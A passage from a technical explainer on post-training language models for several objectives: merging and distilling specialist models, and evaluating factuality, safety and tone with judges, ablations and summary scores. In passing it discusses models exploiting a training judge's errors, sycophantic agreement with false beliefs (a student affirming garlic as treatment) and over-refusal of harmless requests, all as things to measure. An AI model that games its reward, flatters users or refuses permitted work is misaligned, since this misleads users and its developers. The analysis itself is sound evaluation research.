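Most of this distillation may be unnecessary if specialists remain close to their common starting point. For *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained five specialists from one model that handles text and images. The specialists covered scientific reasoning, general questions about images, documents, computer interfaces and physical environments. The researchers then distilled them into student models with different starting points.

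| Student's starting point | Average before distillation | Average after 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1 | 66.5 |
| Fine-tuned on data from all domains | 65.9 | 69.0 |
| Document specialist | 68.4 | 69.7 |
| Equal merge of specialists | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| Merge with tuned coefficients | 68.5 | 69.8 |

Using the best specialist in each domain gives an average score of 70.9. Merging the specialists with equal weights closed 74% of the gap between the original model and that score, before any distillation. Fifty distillation updates then closed two-thirds of the remaining gap. Distillation from the original model took 200 updates to reach the merged model's initial score. Tuning the merge coefficients raised that initial score by almost a point but made no difference after distillation.

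The merge adds up each specialist's changes to the original weights instead of averaging whole models. If θ₀ is the original model and θₖ is specialist k, the result is

θ₀ + α₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + … + αₙ(θₙ − θ₀).

When the coefficients α add up to 1, this is the same as averaging the specialists. To reduce clashes, Chang and colleagues also randomly dropped some changes and enlarged the rest to compensate.

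On-policy responses may not be essential either. Off-policy distillation trains the student on text it did not write, such as the teachers' answers. As Chang and colleagues summarise it, *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), by Roy Xie, Dan Friedman and colleagues, found that carefully tuned off-policy distillation matched the on-policy method for text specialists with a common base. It also found that merging weights recovered most of the gains. For developers with similar specialists, averaging the weights and then doing ordinary fine-tuning is therefore a sensible baseline to try before building a system that serves several teachers at once.

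### When specialists have moved far apart

Distillation recovers less from specialists that have moved further from the student. In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained five specialists from Qwen3-4B, using reinforcement learning for finance and instruction following, and SFT for medicine, law and tool use. Distilling them back into Qwen3-4B recovered most of what the reinforcement learning specialists had learned but little of what the SFT specialists had. On a tool-use test, the specialist scored 66.7, while the student rose only from 5.3 to 7.9.

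The researchers measured recovery on a scale where 0 is the student's original score and 100 is the teacher's, and averaged it over the five domains. Distillation alone reached 42.8, compared with 53.8 when it started from an equal merge and 59.0 when it started from a mixed round of SFT.

The proposed method continues merging during distillation. Every 25 updates, it checks the student on a validation set for each domain. If the student has recovered 60% or less of a domain teacher's gain, the method adds 0.3 times that teacher's weight changes to the student, then resumes distillation. The method scored 86.9, and the student's tool-use score rose to 69.3, slightly above the teacher's.

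Adding the same total changes at the start gave a recovery of 79.0, while adding them to a student after ordinary distillation gave only 23.3. Kim and colleagues also found that a starting point with a higher score could lead to a worse final model. The starting score measures what the student can already do, but distillation depends on whether the student writes text that the teachers can usefully continue.

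In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied six specialists, each trained with large-scale SFT and reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of the specialists' average gain over the student each method recovered.

| Method | Gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers | 10.7 |
| Equal average of weights | 24.1 |
| Plain multi-teacher distillation | 30.0 |
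| Best weight-merging method | 42.3 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 79.8 |
| Liang and colleagues' full recipe | 97.0 |

The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. The student averaged 70.1 and the specialists 73.7, so plain distillation gained 1.1 points and the full recipe gained 3.5. But plain distillation lowered the score in one domain, agentic business tasks, from 72.9 to 69.3.

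The poor result for fine-tuning does not necessarily contradict Roy Xie and colleagues, who carefully tuned their off-policy method. Every trained baseline used the batch size and learning rate from Liang and colleagues' own recipe, which may not have suited fine-tuning. The other plausible explanation is the distance between the specialists and the student.

The full recipe starts from an average of the student and all six specialists. It trains mainly on prompts that a specialist answers better than the original student, and it gives each teacher equal weight. It also uses a frozen copy of the merged starting point as an extra teacher, to stop the student drifting too far. Removing this extra teacher lowered recovery in the main stage from 91.3% to 60.8%, and starting from the unmerged student lowered it to 71.4%. Ten final updates improved general reasoning, the one ability that still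 lagged. Training took 585 GPU hours in total, not counting the time to train the specialists.

The method of averaging the loss mattered as much as any other choice. When Liang and colleagues averaged it over all tokens instead of giving teachers equal weight, recovery fell to 60.7%. General reasoning responses averaged 5,500 tokens and perception responses 1,100, so averaging over tokens gives a reasoning prompt five times the influence of a perception prompt, a weighting that a developer can introduce without meaning to.

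The effect could be much larger for safety, because refusals are short. A 200-token refusal has one-hundredth the weight of a 20,000-token coding task under a token average. Beam's distillation loss averages over tokens, so the number of safety prompts and the length of their responses both determine how much weight safety gets. Chang and colleagues also averaged over tokens and got good results, which suggests that the choice matters less when specialists are close together.

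### Separate teachers for factuality, safety and tone

Specialists are easiest to merge when each has its own prompts. A routing rule can send mathematics prompts to one teacher and coding prompts to another, because the two rarely need to supervise the same answer. Factuality, safety and tone apply to almost every answer, so a routing rule cannot separate them by prompt.

A developer could send each prompt to several teachers, as Reflection AI did for instruction following. Suppose teacher 1 supervises a share r of the responses and teacher 2 supervises the rest. The student then minimises

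r · KL(p ‖ q₁) + (1 − r) · KL(p ‖ q₂).

If the student can set its probabilities freely, the solution is

p ∝ q₁ʳ · q₂¹⁻ʳ,

a weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. It is different from answering like one teacher half the time and like the other the rest of the time. A reply becomes rare if either teacher gives it a very low probability.

To see the effect in the garlic example, suppose the original model gives each of the four replies 25% of the time, and training a specialist multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(4s), where s is the reply's score on that specialist's objective. The last column shows a student that learns equally from the factuality and tone specialists.

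| Response | Factuality specialist (%) | Tone specialist (%) | Student of both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm agreement that garlic is working | 1.3 | 76.3 | 19.7 |
| Blunt correction, with an order to see a doctor today | 47.2 | 1.4 | 16.1 |
| Sympathetic refusal to discuss the treatment | 4.3 | 6.9 | 10.8 |
| Correction that acknowledges the fear and urges care today | 47.2 | 15.4 | 53.4 |

The student gives the gentle correction more often than either teacher, because it is the only reply that is reasonably likely under both. However, about one time in five, the student still tells the user that garlic is working.

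A blended reward would also produce exactly the last column. The geometric mean of the two specialists multiplies a reply's probability by e^(4(f + t)/2), where f and t are its factuality and tone scores, and training on the average of the two scores does the same. The weight on each objective equals the share of responses sent to its teacher.

Real distillation only approximates this calculation, because it works token by token and treats the text so far as fixed. Still, the calculation is consistent with the rewarded soups experiment on summaries, where merging worked about as well as blending.

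Separate teachers still have practical advantages for such objectives. The developer can fix a faulty safety judge and retrain one teacher, or try a new balance by repeating only the merge. But splitting prompts between teachers is equivalent to a weighted sum, so it does not enforce a firm rule that accuracy comes before warmth. To get that rule, the developer needs at least one teacher that has already learned it, for example from a gated reward that gives no credit to warm but false answers. The developer can then send conversational prompts to that teacher alone and keep the other specialists for tasks such as mathematics and coding.

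## Evaluating each objective and the interactions between them

After training, a developer needs to know whether each reward, stage or specialist improved its own objective and how it affected the others. There is no standard way to measure this. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gains in safety can reduce accuracy, and no framework exists for navigating such trade-offs. Developers can at least choose measures that a model cannot improve simply by abstaining, refusing or agreeing.

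### Measures in pairs

Factuality needs three figures: how often a model answers correctly, how often it answers wrongly and how often it declines. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 questions on 42 topics to 36 models, without search tools. The prompt told the models that abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then marked each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted, which gave three measures:

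- Accuracy = correct answers / all questions.
- Hallucination rate = incorrect answers / all questions the model did not answer correctly.
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions.

The table uses the published figures to work out what four models did with every 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partly correct | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
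| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5 gave ten more wrong answers per 100 questions, so their index scores differ. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku have similar index scores, although GPT-5 gave more than twice as many right answers and more than twice as many wrong ones. A model that declined every question would score 0 on the index and would have ranked fourth of the 36 models.

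Except for partly correct answers, the index equals Beam's average calibration reward multiplied by 200, minus 100. A higher index therefore shows that Beam's training worked as intended, but not whether the model learned more facts or declined more questions, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* tracks the three rates separately.

Results for the smallest model in *Jais 3* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models, show that a single rate can be misleading. On AA-Omniscience, its hallucination rate was 14.9%, compared with 61.1% for Qwen3.5-2B, but its accuracy was 4.8%. These figures imply that it answered about 19% of the questions and got about three-quarters of those wrong. The Jais 3 models also abstained less often at a low reasoning setting, so a developer should measure accuracy, hallucination and abstention rates at every setting that users can choose.

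Combining the rates into one score can bring back the problem. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company behind AA-Omniscience, gives accuracy 10% of the weight in its general index of model ability and non-hallucination 5%. If the two percentages enter the index unscaled, a model that declined every question would earn 5 of those 15 points, more than the 4 points for a model that answered every question and got 40% right.

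For safety, the two rates to measure together are harmful compliance and over-refusal. Beam answered 11.1% of harmful requests and failed to answer 18.5% of harmless ones. How much each rate matters depends on what users ask. If these rates held for 1,000 sensitive requests and only ten were harmful, Beam would answer about one harmful request and fail to answer about 183 harmless ones. Both rates are also averages across conversation turns and categories of harm, so a developer needs the results for each category to find a serious weakness in any one.

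Evaluations of tone should pair human ratings with a sycophancy test. One such test adds a user's false belief to each question, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. If a model answers 80% of the plain questions correctly and 65% of the same questions after the user states a false belief, the 15-point difference measures sycophancy separately from ignorance. The test should also include users who state correct beliefs, because otherwise a model that contradicted everyone would pass. OpenAI had favourable user feedback on its April 2025 update to GPT-4o but no sycophancy evaluation to compare it with.

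Human ratings cannot replace this test, because tone affects how people judge facts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to answer either assertively or cautiously and hid the instruction from the crowdworkers who checked the answers. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones. Assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality, at 0.68.

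### Evaluators that took no part in training

A training score can rise because the responses got better or because the model learned to produce what the judge overrates. The score alone doesn't show which happened, since the judge makes the same mistakes in both cases. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an undated article about search systems, argues that an evaluation loses its meaning once systems learn to imitate its judge. A developer can detect this problem by tracking scores from a second evaluator. If the training score keeps rising while the second score stays flat, the model is probably exploiting the training judge's mistakes.

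Fully independent evaluators are hard to find. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used the original VeriScore instead of their fast version for the final evaluation, but they call this only partial evidence against overfitting. The two versions work similarly, so they probably share many errors.

A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. If N judges have an average correlation of γ with one another, they carry about as much information as

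N / (1 + (N − 1)γ)

uncorrelated judges. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.49 among 13 judges on two datasets and 0.71 on a third. By this formula, the panel was worth 1.9 independent judges on the first two datasets and 1.4 on the third. Some of the correlation presumably comes from judges agreeing about real quality, so these figures may be too pessimistic. Still, the benefit of adding judges tailed off after about three.

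The evaluator should also come from a different model family than the model it evaluates. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that judges tend to favour their own family even when the criteria are objective. In one study it covers, judges accepted wrong answers from their own family up to half of the time.

If the evaluator changes partway through a project, the resulting change in scores can look like an effect of training. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers as right or wrong. The models differed little in accuracy, but switching from one to another changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and a more detailed prompt lowered leniency by 28.9 points.

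Even updating a judge to a newer version can change its scores. In Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score of the same student essays by 133 points out of 1,000. Scoring a fixed set of 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study, while the smallest change took about 100 essays. A developer can check for such changes by scoring a fixed set of model responses with both versions of the judge.

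Automated judges are least reliable when they compare similar models. *The Progress Illusion* (2025) found that the judges' agreement with people was worryingly low for models of similar ability. Two versions of a model that differ in one reward are usually similar, so human ratings are most valuable for comparing them.

### Attributing a change to one component

To find out what a component did, a developer can run an ablation, which means removing the component, retraining from the same starting point and measuring every objective again. Comparing the model before and after a whole stage gives weaker evidence, because a stage usually changes the prompts, rewards and settings together.

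The effect of a component can depend on what else is in the reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues showed this by training models with neither the detail term nor the relevance term, with each one alone, and with both. The table gives the effect of adding each term, calculated from the results reported earlier with the smaller weight on detail.

| Term added | Other term | Change in precision (points) | Change in win rate (points) |
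|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | Relevance absent | +4.8 | −6.6 |
| Detail | Relevance present | −1.0 | −2.6 |
| Relevance | Detail absent | −1.6 | +10.9 |
| Relevance | Detail present | −7.4 | +14.9 |

The measured effect of the relevance term on precision depends on which rewards are compared. Removing the term from the full reward raises precision by 7.4 points, while adding it to a reward for precision alone lowers precision by 1.6 points. The difference is probably due to the padding described earlier, which inflated precision until the relevance term discouraged it.

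Testing every combination of n components takes 2ⁿ training runs, while removing one at a time takes n + 1. With six rewards, that is 64 runs versus seven. Removing one at a time can miss the importance of components that do the same job. If two rewards both discourage sycophancy, removing either one changes little, so both look unnecessary, but removing both would let sycophancy grow.

Removing a reward also gives the others more influence. Because GRPO standardises the total reward, the update stays about the same size and the remaining rewards determine more of its direction. If factuality rises after a developer removes the tone reward, the two rewards may have conflicted, or the factuality reward may just have gained influence. Repeating the run with a smaller tone weight helps show how the trade-off changes.

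Training on one component alone shows what that component can do by itself, but not what it adds to a blend. Hua and colleagues trained this way to measure transfer between their negotiation settings.

Ablations are practical for small models and late stages. Liang and colleagues could remove parts of their merging recipe one at a time because a full run took 585 GPU hours, not counting the specialists. Reflection AI's reinforcement learning campaign for Beam used about 10,500 GPUs over four weeks, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. If all the GPUs ran throughout, the campaign took about 7 million GPU hours, too many to repeat for each reward.

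Developers of large models rely on ablations with smaller models or shorter runs, whose results may not carry over. When Reflection AI enlarged Beam's alignment expert, over-refusal fell by almost half, so an ablation on the smaller model could have greatly overstated how much over-refusal the safety reward would cause in the larger one.

### Combining results into one score

A developer comparing dozens of variants eventually needs a summary. Reflection AI's procedure, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, starts by putting every benchmark on a common scale. If s is the model's score, f is the score of a model that the company wants at least to match and h is the score of a stronger target model, the normalised score is

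z = (s − f) / (h − f).

A score equal to the lower reference becomes 0 and one equal to the upper reference becomes 1. The company then averages these scores within each category and across categories, with equal weights.

The weights are less equal than they look. One extra point on a benchmark adds

1 / (number of categories × number of benchmarks in the category × (h − f))

to the overall score. Suppose there are five categories. In a category with one benchmark and references of 60 and 80, a point adds 0.01. In a category with four benchmarks, a point on one with references of 20 and 70 adds 0.001. A developer looking for the easiest way to raise the summary would therefore work on the first benchmark.

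Reflection AI also keeps normalised scores below 0 and above 1. With lower and upper references of 88 and 90, a score of 94 becomes 3, which is high enough to offset poor results elsewhere in the category. As development progressed, the company replaced the upper references with stronger models, so summaries that use different references are not comparable.

Equal averages can also hide a failure completely. Suppose two models have these normalised scores.

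| Model | Factuality | Tone | Safety | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The average ranks the two models equally, although A is much less safe. A geometric mean would rank B higher, at 0.70 to A's 0.62, but it does not work with the negative scores that Beam's normalisation allows. A simpler fix is to set a minimum score for each category and compare averages only among models that meet every minimum.

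To judge whether a difference could be due to the choice of test questions, Reflection AI uses a paired bootstrap:

1. It draws a new set of tasks at random from the original ones, with replacement, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all.
2. It recalculates both models' summaries on that set and records the difference.
3. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% confidence interval.

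If the interval excludes zero, the company treats the difference as statistically significant. Pairing narrows the interval because two models usually fail on the same tasks. Suppose each model solves 70% of 400 tasks, and on 10% of the tasks one succeeds and the other fails. The paired interval extends about 3 points either side of the difference, compared with 6 points if each model had attempted a different set of 400 tasks.

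The interval accounts only for the choice of tasks, not for errors by the judge or variation between training runs, so a developer who trained the same recipe again might get a different result. Comparing many variants also risks false positives. If 20 variants were all equal to the baseline, about one would still appear significantly different. Reflection AI also used the summary as a target for improvement, so some of the gains it recorded could be due to chance.

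### Whether raters can score attributes separately

A summary also assumes that the scores behind it measure different things, but Beam's nine attribute ratings largely measured the same thing. Their common quality factor had a correlation of 0.95 with overall preference, so it accounts for about 90% of the variation in preference. The ratings may overlap because good responses are good in most respects, because raters let an overall impression influence every rating (the halo effect), or both. Correlations alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

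Hosking and colleagues showed annotators some responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant, but their claims were no less true. They told annotators to judge factuality without regard to the request, yet annotators still marked these responses as less factual and more self-contradictory. Ratings for repetition and formatting did not fall in the same way, so the halo effect was strongest on errors that take effort to check.

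Model judges also have trouble keeping criteria apart. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o on five criteria. Correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on the same factor, while safety and conciseness hardly did. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found rank correlations above 0.93 between most of the same criteria across four judges. For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, the criteria explained only about a tenth of the variation in overall verdicts, so a developer could not rely on that judge's separate scores to explain why one model won.

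An irrelevant fact can also create a halo effect. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that adding a sentence saying that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model changed its ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points.

One remedy is to ask about each criterion in a separate call, so that the judge has not just scored the others. Sunkavalli tested this on essays with six inexpensive judges. He measured halo as the correlation left between criteria after a statistical model accounted for essay quality and judge severity. Separate calls reduced the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. They may not be enough on every task, because Feuer and colleagues found that scoring criteria one at a time changed the scores a lot but not the ranking of models.

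Human raters are not clearly less prone to halo than model judges. When Sunkavalli compared judges and trained people on the same essays and criteria, no judge showed more halo than the worse of the two human raters. An earlier comparison across different sets of essays had suggested that judges show more halo than people, and he considers the question open.

The halo effect also makes it harder to interpret Beam's finding that preference depended less on coverage and more on focus as the model improved. The shift could be real, since early checkpoints may have left out parts of the request, while later ones covered it and differed mainly in how much extra they added. But when ratings are strongly correlated, small changes in the data can greatly change the estimates of their separate weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* does not settle how much of the shift was real, but collecting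 new labels is sensible in either case.

A developer can test for a halo effect by changing one attribute of a reply and keeping the rest the same. The blunt and gentle replies to the garlic prompt make the same medical claims, so they should get the same factuality score. If a judge rates the gentle one as more factual, training for tone will appear to improve factuality even if no fact has changed. The developer can also run the reverse test by adding one false claim to a reply and checking whether its tone score stays the same.

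### Testing objectives on the same prompt

A model that does well on separate benchmarks may not meet several objectives at once. Suppose 80% of its responses are accurate, 80% are safe and 80% have a suitable tone. The share that meets all three objectives could be anywhere from 40%, if no response fails more than one, to 80%, if the same responses fail all three. Separate benchmarks use different prompts, so they can't show how much the failures overlap. To measure that, a developer also needs prompts like the garlic one, with every response scored on all three objectives.

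Merged models need a further test because they may learn to imitate whichever teacher usually handles a certain kind of prompt, which Reflection AI calls split-braining. Such a model might reason well when a prompt looks like a mathematics exercise but poorly when the same problem comes up in conversation, and each teacher's own benchmarks would not reveal this.

The company tested Beam by putting difficult reasoning problems inside conversational prompts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found no significant drop in reasoning performance, but it gives no scores. While building the prompts, the company also found that models sometimes did not respond to small changes, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger conversational cues before they behaved like the alignment teacher. The agentic teacher's behavior therefore seems harder to displace than the alignment teacher's.

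The published test checks only whether the model still reasons well in conversation. For factuality, safety and tone, it matters more whether the model keeps its conversational behavior in reasoning tasks such as coding. Suppose the user with the kidney infection has stopped taking antibiotics and asks for a short program to schedule their garlic doses. The request looks like coding, which Beam's routing rule sent entirely to the agentic teacher, but a good answer still has to warn the user that garlic is no substitute for antibiotics. A developer could present the same medical facts in a conversation and in a coding task, then compare how often the model corrects the false belief. A much lower rate in the coding task would be evidence of split-braining.
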